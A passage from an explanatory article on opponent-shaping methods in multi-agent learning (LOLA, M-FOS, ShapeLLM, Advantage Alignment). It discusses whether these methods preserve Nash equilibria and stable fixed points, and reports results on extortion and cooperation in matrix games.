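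Even the better logistic point isn't a strong Nash equilibrium, because both players' losses would fall if both raised their parameters from 5.03 to about 5.3. Each loss would fall by less than 0.005, but the definition doesn't depend on the size of the gain, so this point fails it just as one where the players could gain a great deal would.

### Should a learner respect the game's fixed points?

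Letcher and colleagues argue for preserving fixed points by analogy with gradient descent on a single loss. Gradient descent provably reaches local minima where the Hessian is invertible, and the closest counterparts to these minima in a game are stable fixed points. Letcher and colleagues regard positive semi-definiteness as a "minimal requirement" for any method that claims to generalise gradient descent. On this view, a learning rule that can't stay at stable fixed points fails a basic requirement, even if it does well elsewhere.

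Holding to the game's fixed points also makes it much easier to predict where training will end. Those points depend only on the game, while LOLA's resting points also depend on α, a setting of the algorithm. In the matching-pennies variant, raising α from 0.1 to 0.6 turns player 2's gain into a loss, although the game hasn't changed.

The opposing argument starts from a point Letcher acknowledges, that a player's parameters at a Nash equilibrium are optimal only if the other players' parameters stay fixed. Learning players change theirs, so a player who cares about its losses over the whole of training may reasonably accept a small loss now if the other player's response will reduce its later losses by more. A LOLA player with a naive partner gains this way in the tandem game.

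Both arguments are sound within their limits, because they concern different questions. Preserving fixed points protects players from a mutual push whose outcome none of them can predict. But those points may be bad outcomes, and preserving them rules out moves that would benefit everyone. A player would need to know more than ξ and H to tell a risky move from a beneficial one.

### What later shaping methods do

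Later methods mostly treat influence over other learners as the goal. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) makes this explicit by turning the learning process into a larger game. In each move of the larger game, M-FOS chooses a policy for one whole episode of the original game, and the other player then learns from that episode. M-FOS searches for the way of choosing policies that brings it the most reward over many episodes. This search gives no special status to fixed points of the original game.

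The resulting player exploits weaker learners. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's article on the method, M-FOS did better than mutual cooperation against every other algorithm tested in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Even against an opponent that could see its next policy in advance and train a near-optimal response, M-FOS averaged a loss of 0.71 per round, compared with a loss of 1 under mutual cooperation. It had learned *extortion*, a strategy that punishes defection and usually, but not always, rewards cooperation. The other player does best by cooperating, but always ends up with less than the extorter.

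Two M-FOS players cooperated after training in which a second M-FOS player gradually replaced a naive learner. When the researchers rewarded M-FOS for the average result of both players, it also led other learners to cooperate fully. But they leave open whether M-FOS preserves stable fixed points, which they say only SOS has done among shaping methods so far. They also ask whether two M-FOS players might settle at a bad equilibrium.

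Garcia Segura and colleagues extended this approach to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. Both players are two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The ordinary learner updates after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updates only after five episodes and tries to maximise its total reward across all five. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of past outcomes, so it can observe how the other player's behaviour changes. They list an algorithm and experiments as their contributions, but no guarantee about fixed points.

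This aim can differ greatly from reaching an equilibrium. In one of their results, the shaper exploited an ordinary learner in iterated matching pennies, a zero-sum game. At equilibrium, neither player can earn more than the game's fixed value, so the shaper can beat that value only by keeping the other player from converging to equilibrium.

Advantage Alignment gives players a bonus for actions that help the other player. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) state that this bonus contributes no gradient at a Nash equilibrium, so players who have reached one stay there. They say this ensures that their algorithms maintain stable strategic outcomes. But it doesn't guarantee that players will converge to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, naive learners stay at the equilibrium if they start there but do not converge to it from other points.

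The claim also seems too broad. Suppose two players play one round of matching pennies, after which player 1 decides whether to give player 2 a point, at no cost to itself. If both choose heads half the time, and player 1 gives the point half the time regardless of the result, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the bonus in the published formula multiplies player 1's earlier advantage by player 2's current one. Player 1's earlier advantage is positive after a win and negative after a loss, so the bonus favors giving the point after a win and withholding it after a loss, which moves the players away from the equilibrium.

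The claim does hold when the players choose every action at the equilibrium with certainty, because all the relevant advantages are then zero. Always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is one such equilibrium, so this guarantee too applies to bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the example with the extra point, player 1 leaves the equilibrium by starting to reciprocate, which is how shaping produces cooperation.

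Duque and colleagues also prove that LOLA's shaping term can take a similar form, a sum of products of the two players' advantages. LOLA doesn't preserve Nash equilibria in general, so this form alone can't guarantee that an algorithm preserves them. Their experiments instead test how trained players fare against a range of opponents. In the Coin Game, players on a small grid earn a point for any coin they collect but lose three when the other player takes a coin of their colour. Advantage Alignment players cooperated with copies of themselves and with players who always cooperate, and players who always defect could not exploit them.
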